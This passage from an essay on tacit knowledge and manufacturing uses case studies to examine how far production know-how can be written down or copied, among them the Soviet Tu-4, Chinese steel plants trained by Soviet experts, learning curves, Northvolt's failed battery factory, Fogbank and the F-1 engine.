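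The engine is the clearest example of how much this experience helped. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years and had developed their own from them. Tupolev used a Soviet engine instead of copying the B-29's Wright engine. Ingenium's *An American in Moscow* notes that the Soviet engine's cylinders resembled those of a Wright engine that the country had made since the late 1930s. He was therefore drawing on an earlier transfer that the American company had agreed to.

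The hardest parts to copy were those Soviet industry had the least experience making, such as plastics, radar and the analogue computers that aimed the guns by remote control. Engineers reproduced these too, so strong general engineering, a working sample and an almost unlimited budget could make up for a lack of experience with a particular component.

Stalin insisted on an exact copy for much the same reason as Intel's managers later did. Changing one part could force changes to others, and nobody had time to work them all out. Tupolev followed the order loosely where he had to, as with the metal sheet and the engine, but resisted suppliers who wanted to substitute their own products. He also had to consider that Lavrentiy Beria, the feared former secret police chief who oversaw the project, might treat a harmless alteration as treason.

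Beria's role makes the case a poor guide to what an ordinary firm could do. Ministries appointed senior officials to answer to him personally for late or faulty parts, so suppliers who might have ignored a commercial customer for months had strong reasons to deliver on time. At the main factory, people worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and thousands of them had to learn new skills.

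The evidence also has limits. CBS News describes a 12-year Smithsonian investigation that drew on interviews and newly declassified documents, but according to Smithsonian magazine, much of what historians know comes from Leonid Kerber, one of Tupolev's own engineers. Historians are also more likely to write about a spectacular copy than about one that never flew. A first flight is an early milestone, and the first 20 aircraft went into a test programme. The new engines suffered fires in their intake systems.

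Even with these reservations, the Tu-4 is strong evidence that a complex product can be transferred without the people who make it. The Soviet Union, which had a large aircraft industry, copied the B-29 in two years. The dye makers had nothing comparable to take apart. They could buy a German dye and analyse it, but they could not learn from it how to make the dye at a good yield.

### Soviet machines with and without Soviet teachers

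It is impossible to tell from a single case how more or less help would have changed the outcome. Chinese steelmaking in the 1950s comes closer to an experiment. The Soviet Union agreed to help China build huge industrial complexes, known as the 156 Projects although only 139 went ahead. Twenty of these made steel, and together they contained 304 plants, each modelled on one of 14 Soviet plants.

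Soviet planners meant every plant to receive both modern machinery, with its blueprints, and a team of experts who would stay for about three years to train the Chinese staff. In July 1960, after the two governments had fallen out, the Soviet Union suddenly recalled its experts and stopped sending equipment. By then 98 of the steel plants had received both, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither. The last group kept using the old Chinese equipment that every plant had used while it waited.

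Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, followed all 304 plants until 2000. The comparison is fair only if luck decided which plants were still waiting in 1960, and there is good evidence that it largely did. Soviet factories had taken on more orders than they could fill, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment bound for China. Experts had to learn to run machines that were new to them, and their interpreters were slow to learn Chinese. Officials could not easily redirect help to the most promising plants, because each machine, expert and interpreter had been prepared for a specific project.

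Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to get a copy of the same blast furnace in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. The trainers reached Baotou in 1958 and had to go home before they could continue to Tangshan. The American specialist M. Gardner Clark visited all three plants in the early 1960s.

| Plant | What arrived before the split | What Clark found |
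|---|---|---|
| Baotou | Furnace and training | Systematic quality control and high-quality steel |
| Tangshan | Furnace only | A modern plant with flawed products and enormous amounts of scrap |
| Taiyuan | Neither | Equipment like that of a 1930s factory |

At Tangshan, Clark wrote, workers were copying Soviet designs and products "without thinking".

#### Measuring the two effects

To find out whether this pattern held more widely, Giorcelli and Li estimated an equation of this form for each plant i in year t:

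log(output) = aᵢ + cₜ + β(τ)·Mᵢ + γ(τ)·Kᵢ + error

M is 1 if the plant received Soviet machines and 0 otherwise, and K is 1 if it also received training. aᵢ removes lasting differences between plants, and cₜ removes anything that affected all of them in a given year, such as a national shortage. τ is the number of years since the plant received its transfer or was due to receive it. β is the advantage of plants with only machines over plants with neither machines nor training, and γ is the further advantage of plants that also had training. Both can change from year to year.

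Machines alone made no clear difference to the plants that received them for the first two years, probably because nobody had taught the staff to use them. After seven years, output at these plants was 12% higher than at plants that had received nothing. The lead then shrank, and after 20 years it was no longer statistically significant.

Plants with training produced 7.9% more than the machines-only plants after two years. The gap grew to 19.1% after 20 years and 48.7% after 40. The 40-year gap comes from about one percentage point of extra growth a year. The gaps in productivity were almost the same, since the plants used similar numbers of workers and similar amounts of coke and iron.

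The machines-only plants still made steel, but the missing training affected how well they produced and, above all, what they did when their machines grew old. In an earlier summary, Giorcelli and Li estimated that the Soviet equipment had a working life of about 20 years. Its advantage ran out at about that age, so the decline does not necessarily mean that anyone forgot how to run it. By the late 1960s, continuous casting, a method that turns molten steel directly into slabs or bars, had begun to make the Soviet machines obsolete. Plants with trained staff were considerably more likely to adopt it, while plants that had only the machines were no more likely to do so than plants that had received nothing.

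#### Checking the comparison

Several other things could have produced the gap, and Giorcelli and Li test most of them.

In the five years before the transfer, trends in output and productivity did not differ significantly between the three groups. The groups also had similar workforces, distances to coal and planned delivery dates, so there is little sign that better plants received more help. The results barely change when all of Manchuria is left out. Thirty plants there stood on the sites of factories from the Japanese occupation, so their staff might have had a head start.

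Giorcelli and Li find no systematic difference between the groups in the inputs, loans or production targets they received, or in the share of profits they could keep. These comparisons matter because officials in a planned economy set targets and hand out materials, so they could have favoured the trained plants afterwards. Giorcelli and Li also do not find that the trained plants had better-connected local politicians, or that famine or the later campaign to build industry inland affected one group more than another. According to the historical records, the Cultural Revolution had little effect on any of these plants.

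Managers might have exaggerated their output, but the data come from internal reports that other steelmakers checked and that customers could compare with the steel they received. The trained plants also did better on measures of quality, which managers would gain little from inflating unless the steel was usable. Over time, the trained plants scrapped 7% to 16% less of their output than the machines-only plants, and customers rejected 6% to 19% less of it.

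These checks make the result convincing, but they can't prove that the groups were identical, because a test can miss a small difference. The 304 plants also belonged to only 20 complexes, so the study has fewer independent cases than the number of plants suggests, although Giorcelli and Li allow for this in their margins of error. In other industries, firms that had received training also had 41.5% higher value added in 1985 than firms that had received only machines. This evidence is weaker because Giorcelli and Li had no earlier figures to compare.

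#### What the Soviet experts taught

Both groups had machines and blueprints, and only one had experienced people, but the result can't be attributed to tacit knowledge alone because much of what those people taught was already explicit. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry and attended lectures on planning and organisation. Supervisors learned statistical methods, quality control and how to manage workers.

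Many of the methods that raised output could also have been written down in a short manual. The experts introduced regular sampling of molten iron, which cut the time needed to find its composition from 50 minutes to two and let workers correct a batch before it was finished. They had each shift inspect its machines and hand them over in good order to the next shift. They also taught engineers to service equipment before it broke down, so the trained plants lost less time to unexpected stoppages.

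Factories still needed people who could understand the manuals, and in 1957 fewer than 35% of engineering and technical staff in Chinese factories had studied beyond technical middle school. The Soviet teachers' classes gave staff some of the background that Japan had spent decades building through schools and colleges before its factories could make full use of translated books. The classes raised the plants' absorptive capacity, which would help explain why the teachers' effect kept growing after they left. The trained plants set up research laboratories and schools for technicians, and over the years they employed more engineers than the untrained plants.

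The experts probably passed on tacit knowledge too, since someone who spends up to three years beside a furnace will correct many mistakes that lectures don't cover. But their duties also included sharing technical data and designs, and when they left in 1960 they took the relevant materials with them. A plant they never visited could therefore have lacked documents as well as advice.

China's isolation may have made the training more valuable than it would be elsewhere. Until 1978, a Western embargo kept the machines-only plants from hiring foreign consultants or sending staff abroad to learn. They might have learned from the trained Chinese plants, but those plants needed their engineers, who were scarce. A large steelmaker at Anshan did send skilled workers to new plants in other regions, but Giorcelli and Li found no sign that any went to the plants in their comparison groups. Know-how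 did spread to the trained plants' suppliers and customers, which became more productive than firms with similar links to the machines-only plants.

The study therefore gives strong evidence that teaching people to use machines is very valuable. It gives much weaker evidence about which parts of the teaching required an experienced person to be present, because no group of plants received the machines with good Chinese textbooks but no teachers.

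## Knowledge that appears only once production starts

Soviet experts could teach Chinese steelworkers to run a furnace because Soviet plants already ran the same design. But some of what engineers at a new plant need to know depends on how its own building, suppliers and staff interact. Experts can't teach this in advance because nobody knows it until production starts.

This kind of gap is easy to mistake for tacit knowledge, because in both cases people learn through practice what the documents leave out. With tacit knowledge, though, someone can already do the job. The shaft firm can send a machinist who hears chatter coming, but nobody at either plant knows the right speed for brass from a new mill until someone has cut some. After that, the answer may be a single number that is easy to write down.

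### The learning curve

Factories tend to get better at making a product as they make more of it, often in a regular pattern. In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published a paper showing that labour costs fell by about a fifth each time the number of aircraft built doubled. The usual formula is

cₙ = c₁·nᵇ

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit, cₙ is the cost of the nth, and b is a negative number that sets how fast the cost falls. (Wright used the average cost of all aircraft built so far, but many later writers use the cost of the latest unit, as here.) On an "80% curve", each doubling cuts the cost to 80% of what it was, so b = log 0.8 / log 2 = −0.322. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth takes 640 and the hundredth takes about 227.

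The first hundred units together take about 32,700 hours, roughly 10,000 more than if each had taken 227 hours. Learning on the job accounts for the extra time. Improvement also slows. The ninth unit takes just under half as long as the first, but the time doesn't halve again until about the 75th unit, and then not until about the 640th. If the shaft plant makes a steady 20,000 shafts a month, its total output doubles during the second month, but the next doubling takes two months and the one after that takes four.

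The formula describes a pattern but doesn't explain it. Jovanovic and Nyarko (1995) report that the gains range from a few percent in some individual tasks to tenfold in group work such as assembling airframes. They warn that much of what looks like learning by doing comes from costly investments, such as training staff and assigning extra engineers. Firms mostly make these investments at the start, when the curve is steepest.

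The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the best-known explanation in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He argued that people learn by trying to solve the problems they meet in their work. Repeating the same task soon stops teaching them anything, so continued learning requires new situations. Arrow measured experience by the total investment made so far, because each new machine changes the conditions in which people work. He concluded that firms left to themselves would invest too little, since the experience created by their investment also benefits others.

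One of Arrow's examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where output per hour rose by about 2% a year for 15 years without new investment. The figure doesn't show whether the rise came from the workers' skill, the organisation of the work or many small adjustments to old equipment. The cause matters to a firm sending a process abroad, because the firm can write down an adjustment and send it with the drawings, which is harder to do with workers' skill.

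### Why engineers did not foresee the faults

Arrow's argument doesn't explain why engineers can't find the problems at a desk before production begins. To find out why, von Hippel and Tyre (1995), in *How "Learning by Doing" is Done*, studied the 27 faults described earlier, which affected two new circuit-board machines. One used a laser to check tiny dots of solder paste on a board, and the other was a robot arm with a camera that placed chips on the dots. A computer manufacturer had developed both machines for its own factories, so the designers and users had little reason to keep secrets from each other.

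Designers or users had known about five of the faults before installation but had not yet fixed them, while the other 22 surprised everyone. Von Hippel and Tyre took the eventual diagnosis of each fault and asked where the information that could have prevented it had been when the machine was designed.

| Where the information was | Faults |
|---|---|
| The designers had it but did not use it | 10 |
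| It existed in the factory, but the designers did not know it | 5 |
| It did not exist yet, because the machine's users created it later | 5 |
| It did not exist yet, because people working on other parts of the process created it later | 2 |

In one case, the robot's camera sometimes failed to find the metal patterns on a board. The sample boards the factory had given the designers were green, but some boards in production were light yellow, and the camera could not pick out the pattern against yellow. Factory staff knew that the colours varied but hadn't mentioned it because they didn't know it mattered, and the designers hadn't thought to ask. Collins would call this mismatched salience.

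Another fault arose because the designers used adhesive tape in the laboratory, although they knew that the chips would sit on solder paste in production. They used tape to avoid the cost of complying with rules on hazardous materials. The dots of paste were rounded and fairly firm, so a chip slid sideways when its legs came down on the side of a dot.

A third fault arose after the designers had finished their work. Some months after the laser machine arrived, engineers working on another part of the process made the boards' plastic coating slightly thinner to solve a different problem. More laser light then passed through the coating and reflected off metal inside the board, which made the measurements unreliable.

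Each fault arose from a mismatch between the machine and its surroundings. Von Hippel and Tyre call the way people discover these mismatches "interference finding", and compare it to a method for making a metal surface flat. A machinist inks a block known to be flat and rubs the new surface against it. The ink marks the high spots, so the machinist doesn't have to predict where they will be. Similarly, running a machine in a factory turns a hidden mismatch into an obvious failure, which engineers can trace to its cause.

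There are too many possible mismatches for engineers to check them all beforehand. Suppose a machine has 50 properties that might matter and the plant has another 50. Checking all 2,500 pairs, at an hour each, would take one engineer more than a year. The real list would be longer, and it changes during the design. For example, the colour of the boards became relevant only when the designers chose to use a camera.

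Von Hippel and Tyre list ways to catch more faults early, including more realistic laboratory tests, systematic searches for causes of failure, parts already proven in use, and engineers who have seen similar machines fail. All of these cost money, so designers of nuclear power plants use them more than most. A later section considers whether AI could shorten the trials that remain. Tyre and von Hippel's follow-up, *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations* (1997), found that different settings provide different clues and resources for solving a problem, which helps explain why the engineers went back and forth between laboratory and factory.

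The study shows that practice can be necessary even when no hard-to-describe skill is involved. In five cases, someone could have told the designers the relevant fact. In ten, the designers had the fact but had not worked out its consequences. In the remaining seven, nobody could have told them because the fact did not yet exist. But von Hippel and Tyre counted only faults whose cause engineers had diagnosed, so their sample would tend to miss tacit knowledge, since it leaves out faults that operators had learned to work around without being able to say how.

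Most of the mismatches present from the start were discovered within a month of installation, while improvements based on users' experience came later. This could help explain why learning curves are steep at first. It also suggests that a firm can shorten the worst period by having engineers on hand in the first few weeks to diagnose faults as they appear.

### A second shift of new workers

Once engineers had fixed the camera, later operators did not have to learn about yellow boards. A study of a car assembly plant suggests that much of what a factory learns similarly ends up outside its workers' heads. *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) used a major carmaker's records for one production year, which covered nearly 200,000 cars and showed which defects occurred at each of hundreds of steps along the assembly line.

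The average number of defects per car fell by roughly 70% in the first eight weeks, then fell more slowly. The plant began the year with one shift and later added a second, staffed by workers who had not been through those first weeks. If the improvement had come mainly from the first workers' personal skill, the second shift should have begun with many more defects and then improved along its own curve. On the 80% curve above, a new crew starting from scratch would take more than four times as long on its first unit as the old crew took on its hundredth.

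The second shift's defect rate was about as low as the first shift's from the beginning. Steps that caused many defects on one shift also tended to cause many on the other. The two shifts had different workers but used the same equipment and method, which suggests that the equipment or the method caused the defects. Defects rose only slightly when more workers than usual were absent.

Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge. A worker who kept having trouble with a part could report it, and the plant's records would show how often it happened. Engineers or supervisors could then change the tool, the part or the instructions. At the shaft plant, an operator might notice that one grip leaves a mark on the brass, and an engineer might fit softer jaws, so that the night shift could make unmarked shafts without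 knowing about the problem.

This counts against a simple tacit-knowledge account, in which a plant improves because its workers gradually acquire skills they can't explain. If that were the main cause, a new shift could not have acquired the skills so quickly. But the first shift still had to build thousands of defective cars to find out what needed changing, so the result does not show that the carmaker could have written the improvements down before production started.

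The second shift's workers had training and could get advice from the first shift, so they may have picked up some tacit knowledge quickly. The firm had also made cars for decades and had a good system for recording faults, while a new manufacturer would have to build such a system first. Assembly may also be an easier case than turning or welding, because each worker on the line repeats a short task with parts and tools that other people have designed. The study therefore gives strong evidence about where one experienced carmaker stored its learning, but weaker evidence about how a new manufacturer would fare.

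### What the Liberty ships also owed to investment

Building Liberty ships is a classic example of learning by doing. American shipyards built more than 2,700 of these cargo ships during the Second World War, all to nearly the same design. Each time a yard doubled the number it had built, the labour hours per ship fell by 12% to 24%, close to Wright's figure for aircraft. Because the design barely changed, economists could easily attribute the fall to experience.

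In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001), the economist Peter Thompson found from wartime records that earlier studies had left out much of the investment in the yards. Many yards were still under construction when they began building ships, and they kept adding cranes, welding equipment and workshops. A welder with a crane to turn a heavy section can work faster without having learned anything. Because equipment and experience grew together, a study that measured only experience would attribute the effects of both to experience. Including the new equipment reduced the estimated effect of experience by about half.

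Thompson also found that quality fell as the yards sped up. Many Liberty ships developed cracks in their welded hulls, and a few broke in two. Brittle steel and cold seas were partly to blame, but his data also linked faster building to more fractures. Hurried welding takes fewer hours, so it looks like learning in the labour records. The drop in quality explained a smaller part of the productivity gain than investment did.

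A forecast based on another plant's learning curve will be too optimistic if part of that plant's improvement came from new equipment that the firm doesn't plan to buy. Suppose a firm copies the 80% curve from a plant where new equipment accounted for half the effect, measured by the exponent b. Experience alone would then give b = −0.161, and each doubling of cumulative output would cut the hours per unit by only about 11% instead of 20%. If the first unit takes 1,000 hours, a plant without the new equipment would need about 477 hours for its hundredth unit instead of the forecast 227.

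Learning still matters under Thompson's result, since even half of the original effect was large. Some of the investment may also have depended on experience, because managers who have built ten ships know better which crane to buy. But a falling cost curve alone can't show that workers were gaining tacit knowledge, or even that anyone was learning.

### Northvolt

The Swedish company Northvolt recently ran out of money before it had learned to make its product reliably. Peter Carlsson, a former Tesla executive, helped found it to make electric-car batteries in Europe, and it raised about $15 billion from investors, lenders and governments. KrASIA's *Northvolt's fall* reports that the company aimed for a capacity of 150 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year by 2030. Its first factory, in the northern town of Skellefteå, had a planned capacity of 16 GWh.

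Bits&Chips, citing the Financial Times, reports that the factory's output in 2023 was less than 1% of that capacity. One GWh is enough for 20,000 average-sized cars, according to Fortune (2025), so a plant built to supply about 320,000 cars a year made enough batteries for fewer than 3,200. In 2024 Northvolt was still hoping to pass one GWh the following year. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *What does Northvolt's bankruptcy mean for Europe's battery ambitions?* reports that the company struggled to get beyond that level.

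#### Machines from Asia

Northvolt bought much of its equipment from China and South Korea, where most experienced battery manufacturers are. One Chinese supplier, in Wuxi, sent hundreds of workers to Europe, according to KrASIA. Carlsson later blamed the delays partly on less-than-ideal working relations with the equipment makers, which had never had a Western customer. He also mentioned the pandemic and the difficulty of managing staff of many nationalities.

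Project Blue's *Northvolt bankruptcy demonstrates technical and geopolitical challenges of core battery manufacturing* attributes the low yield to inconsistent batches of cells and high material losses. It also cites reports that Northvolt was running imported machines without enough in-house technical understanding. The company had hired senior experts from the Asia-Pacific region but could not get them work permits for nearly a year during the pandemic.

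Knowing how to run a battery factory's machines is not enough to make good cells. The factory coats thin metal foil with a paste, dries and presses it, assembles it into cells, fills them with liquid and charges them for the first time. A small flaw in the coating may not show up until the cell is charged and tested days or weeks later, when the factory may have made thousands more with the same flaw. An installer can therefore confirm that the coating machine runs as specified without knowing whether coatings made from this plant's materials will produce good cells.

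#### How the money ran out

In June 2024 BMW cancelled an order with Northvolt worth about €2 billion after delays. In September Northvolt cut 1,600 jobs, a quarter of its staff, and stopped expanding at Skellefteå. According to Latitude Media, Northvolt also decided to buy cathode material, the main ingredient of a cell's positive electrode, instead of making its own. In November it sought US bankruptcy protection, with about $30 million in cash and $5.8 billion of debt. It filed for bankruptcy in Sweden on 12 March 2025.

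Northvolt (2025) blamed rising capital costs, geopolitical instability, disrupted supplies and changes in demand, but also admitted to "significant internal challenges" in increasing production. Its interim chairman, Tom Johnstone, said output from the main production lines had doubled since September and yield had improved by 50%. The company did not give the yield itself, so the improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, and only the second would suggest the factory was close to success. Northvolt was also looking for a buyer, which gave it a reason to sound hopeful.

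Low output can itself cause a financial crisis. In a hypothetical 16 GWh battery factory, fixed costs of $800 million a year come to $50 per kilowatt-hour at full output but $800 at one GWh. No customer would pay enough to cover that difference, so the factory must borrow to keep running while its engineers look for faults. Because it makes few good cells, it also gets few chances to learn from production.

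#### Experience or business decisions

The order of events suggests that Northvolt's production problems came before its lost orders. BMW withdrew because batteries were late, and Scania had to find another supplier for its electric trucks. The lost orders worsened Northvolt's finances, but they can't explain why the factory had produced so few good cells.

Over-expansion is harder to separate from inexperience. Craig Douglas, an investor at the World Fund, told Fortune in August 2025 that Northvolt kept expanding before it had "a good handle" on what it could produce. Critics quoted in Energy-Storage.news' *Setback for Europe's battery ambitions as Northvolt files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy* similarly said that Northvolt had started work on cathode materials, recycling, energy storage and new battery technology before it had mastered making cells at its first factory. Carlsson accepted that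 he should probably have halted some of the expansion earlier. These projects used money and engineers that could have gone to Skellefteå, so an equally inexperienced firm with fewer projects might have survived long enough to learn.

Others blame the market. Chinese manufacturers had built far more capacity than they needed, and prices were falling, so even a factory that had reached its planned output on time would have struggled to compete. This helps explain why investors lost patience, but it doesn't explain the factory's scrap.

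Experienced manufacturers can also have early losses. The South Korean firm LG Chem had made batteries for years when it opened a factory in Poland, but it reported trouble with yields there in 2019. LG had other factories earning money and could send engineers who had solved similar problems. Northvolt had neither, so the same kind of delay was much more dangerous for it.

Lack of process experience is therefore the most likely main reason for Northvolt's low output, while over-expansion, debt and falling prices probably turned a slow ramp-up into a bankruptcy. The case is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge. Some of what Northvolt lacked was probably routine to engineers in Korea or China, who might have been able to write it down, and some may have been specific to the Skellefteå factory and unknown to anyone. Public reports don't show how much of the scrap came from each kind of missing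 knowledge.

#### A new owner

The American battery company Lyten bought Northvolt's Skellefteå factory and Swedish research centre in early 2026. Evertiq's *Lyten completes acquisition of Northvolt Sweden* (2026) reports that Lyten planned to start selling cells in the second half of the year and to hire more than 600 people, including former staff. The factory was to make Northvolt's type of lithium-ion cell, not the lithium-sulphur batteries Lyten had been developing.

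Matthias Arleth, who heads production at Skellefteå, says the factory became ready to increase output shortly after the bankruptcy. Elektroniktidningen's *Lyten har köpt Northvolt* reports him saying that the factory has shown it can make cells of consistently high quality, and that it will restart one production line at a time. If he is right, Northvolt failed just as its engineers were getting the process under control. But he works for the company trying to revive the factory, and a line that made good cells in 2025 may not do so after a long stop, especially if the people who ran it have left.

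In August 2026 Frederic Hauge, who founded the bankrupt Norwegian battery maker Morrow, criticized Lyten's technology, customer contracts and financing, according to Evertiq's *Hård kritik mot Lyten* (2026). Lyten was trying to buy Morrow's assets at the time. Evertiq's *Lyten söker partner för katodtillverkning i Skellefteå* (2026) reports that by the end of October Lyten was importing its cathode material from Asia and looking for a partner to make it at Skellefteå. Northvolt had given up making its own two years earlier. A new supplier's material may behave differently on the same machines, so the engineers may have to repeat some of their trials even if the old settings survive in the files.

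## How organisations lose the ability to make something

A long halt in production can harm even a factory that once ran well. The drawings and machine settings stay in the files, but operators leave, suppliers change and habits lapse. Economists call this organisational forgetting, the gradual loss of experience that a firm has built up through production. It can happen even if no individual forgets anything. If a machinist who can hear when a cutting tool is about to chatter leaves a shaft plant, the plant loses that skill even though he still has it.

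The usual learning curve counts every unit a plant has ever made, however long ago. To allow for forgetting, economists replace that count with a stock of experience, E, which shrinks a little each month and grows with output:

E(next month) = δ·E(now) + output

δ is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If δ is 1, the plant loses nothing and E is simply its total output so far. If δ is 0.96 and the plant makes nothing for a year, it keeps

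0.96¹² ≈ 0.61

or 61% of its experience. On the 80% learning curve, unit cost varies with E to the power −0.322, so the next unit costs 0.61^−0.322 ≈ 1.17 times as much, an increase of 17%. After two years without production, the increase is about 37%.

Steady production doesn't prevent forgetting either. If a plant loses 4% of its experience each month, E stops growing when it reaches 25 months' output, because the monthly loss then equals the monthly gain. The shaft plant's E would level off at 500,000 shafts, and its unit cost would stop falling. If the plant then halved its output, its unit cost would eventually rise by 25%.

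### The Lockheed L-1011

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, estimated the figure of 0.96 from Lockheed's records of the direct labour hours spent on each L-1011 TriStar, an airliner it built between 1970 and 1984. He used 238 of the 250 aircraft, because the records for the last 12 were incomplete. Earlier studies had mostly used military aircraft, which factories tend to build at a steady rate, so forgetting would have been hard to detect. Output of the L-1011, by contrast, varied from 4 to 42 a year.

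At first, Lockheed's labour hours per aircraft followed an ordinary learning curve. The 112th aircraft took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. But later aircraft took longer, with a second peak at number 181, which Lockheed completed in March 1980. A standard learning curve fitted to all 238 aircraft left about 45% of the variation in hours unexplained, compared with about 9% for a version that allowed for forgetting.

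Changes to the aircraft account for only a small part of the apparent forgetting. From 1978 Lockheed built a new version, the -500, alongside the older ones. It had a shorter fuselage, two fewer doors and a different cargo compartment, so some of the work was new. Benkard therefore counted experience with one version only partly towards the other. He estimated that about 70% carried over, which means that the first -500 needed about 25% more labour than an older version would have needed at the time. This adjustment raised his estimate of δ from 0.952 to 0.960, or from 55% to 61% of experience kept over a year.

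The timing also counts against the new version as the main cause. Hours per aircraft began to rise before Lockheed introduced the -500, and the -500 took more and more labour for about two years afterwards. A machinists' strike in late 1977 is another possible cause, but output was already very low then, and hours peaked more than two years later. Lockheed also does not seem to have been simply keeping idle workers on its books during the slump, because hours per aircraft should then have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked after output had recovered.

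Benkard thinks staff turnover was probably important. A firm that lays people off when orders fall often can't get the same people back. Lockheed's union contract made this worse, because it gave senior workers first claim on better jobs and let them displace junior colleagues during layoffs. Filling one vacancy could move up to ten people into jobs they had to learn.

But he had no records of who left or what they knew. He inferred experience from output alone, so his estimate can't show how much of the lost know-how was tacit or how much a good manual would have saved. He also had little data on investment in equipment, which Thompson found very important in the Liberty shipyards, although Lockheed used the same plants throughout.

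Other industries may forget much less. The car plant that added a second shift seems to have kept most of its learning in equipment and methods, which stay when workers leave. Building an airliner depends more on individual workers, who may spend four weeks on one assembly and so get little repetition. When Benkard wrote, researchers had found organisational forgetting only in aircraft, ships and service franchises, all of which use a lot of labour and have fairly high staff turnover.

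### Fogbank

Lockheed kept building aircraft throughout the slump, so its records can't show what happens when a plant closes for years. The best-known case of such a closure involves Fogbank, the code name for a classified material used in some American nuclear weapons. The government made the material in the 1980s, then closed the plant and dismantled most of it. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the weapons, began a refurbishment programme that needed more Fogbank.

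The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later investigated why the programme had run late. Its report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) found that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

The agency had recognised the risk and sensibly planned to open a new plant early enough to spend two years relearning the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in a small surviving pilot plant, and others would look for a substitute material.

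Little of this happened as planned. The new plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic building schedule and a dispute over safety rules that the programme manager had no authority to settle. Work at the pilot plant stopped for a time when the agency moved the money to other programmes. The agency also dropped the substitute, partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. It had written in a review of an earlier programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

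In March 2007, staff discovered problems with the final batches. The first refurbished weapon, due that September, was finished a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready while it waited. GAO blamed poor risk management and noted that the new plant's opening was delayed by almost exactly as long as the programme.

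Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design the weapons, published its own account in 2009, titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained" (full title from Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*). The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises the article. Most of the original staff were no longer available, so their successors reconstructed the process from historical records. The new process made a purer material, but the material needed one of the old impurities. The original makers had not recognised the impurity's role, which Collins would call unrecognized knowledge.

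In questions and answers from August 2009, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency denied that it had lost the recipe or forgotten how to make the material. It described the problems as normal for any new plant making something so complex, but admitted that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work.

Each account supports a different explanation of the failure. GAO's description of the missing records suggests that some knowledge was never written down, but most of its criticism concerns management, which is unrelated to knowledge. The Los Alamos account suggests that nobody yet understood the process fully. Better records might have helped staff find the impurity sooner, but neither the records nor the retired staff could have explained why it mattered. The agency mainly blames the need to build a new plant,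 which is also unrelated to knowledge, although its admission about staff suggests that it had lost some know-how too.

The Los Alamos account is the most specific about what went wrong in production, and it is compatible with GAO's. If the new plant had opened on time, staff would have had another year to find the impurity before the deadline. The agency's denial is also partly true, because it had never understood the impurity's role and so could not have forgotten it. But it had lost a working process that supplied the impurity anyway. If the old plant had still been running, engineers could have compared it with the new one, as Intel's engineers did when a copied process went wrong.

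None of the accounts gives much evidence of knowledge that can't be written down. A largely new staff got the process working, and once they had identified the impurity, they could add it to the instructions.

Fogbank also became part of a political argument over whether to build new warheads. Supporters cited it as a reason not to rely on refurbishing old ones. Among opponents, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation stressed poor planning and management, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico wrote that restarting production had only needed some emphasis. The latter claim seems too dismissive, since solving the problem took a major effort by several laboratories and factories.

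Better records can help. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says that staff at the now-closed Rocky Flats weapons plant documented every process in detail, and that the laboratory still uses those records to make better-informed decisions. But the laboratory is describing its own work, and records that inform a decision may not replace the people who wrote them.

### Taking apart a Moon rocket's engine

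Rocketdyne, which made the F-1 engine, tried harder than most manufacturers to preserve its know-how. Five F-1s powered the first stage of the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon. According to Day's *A mighty thunderous silence*, the company kept its documents and recorded interviews in which the people who had designed and built the engine described which parts had been difficult to make and what tricks they had learned. Several complete engines also survived in storage and in museums.

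NASA kept the plans for the F-1 engine, contrary to a popular story, but they were not enough to rebuild it. Workers had made each F-1 by hand, with small differences that nobody recorded. By 2012 nobody at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama had real experience with such a large engine of this type, so young engineers there took one apart. Some of the tools they needed no longer existed, so they scanned the engine, designed replacement tools from the scans and 3D-printed at least one of them in metal.

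Inside, the new engineers found a plate with hundreds of hand-drilled holes. In one place, a worker had started drilling in the wrong spot, then moved the drill and carried on. The original team had evidently judged the mark harmless. The new engineers wanted to learn which imperfections were acceptable, because a drawing shows only how the part should look.

They also had questions that the original team could not have answered. Early F-1s had exploded because of violent vibrations in the burning fuel. The designers fixed this by adding metal baffles, but they found the layout by trial and error and never knew whether it was the best one.

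In January 2013 the engineers fired a gas generator, the part that drives the engine's pumps. Space.com's *Blast from the Past* reports that the firing lasted 20 seconds and that one of the generators the engineers had removed came from an engine at the Smithsonian. They had to remake every seal because the old ones had hardened or rotted, and engineers from the original programme advised them. The work shows that a capable team can learn a lot from old hardware, but running a restored part is much easier than making a new engine.

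Around the same time, Rocketdyne and another company, Dynetics, planned a modern version of the engine. Day reports that Dynetics reduced one major section from 5,600 parts to 40, mainly by casting large pieces instead of welding small ones together. As with the bread-making machine, the engineers changed the task so that it would no longer require some of the old skills. NASA ended the studies before anyone built the new engine, so the plan was never fully tested.

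### Can a technology be uninvented?

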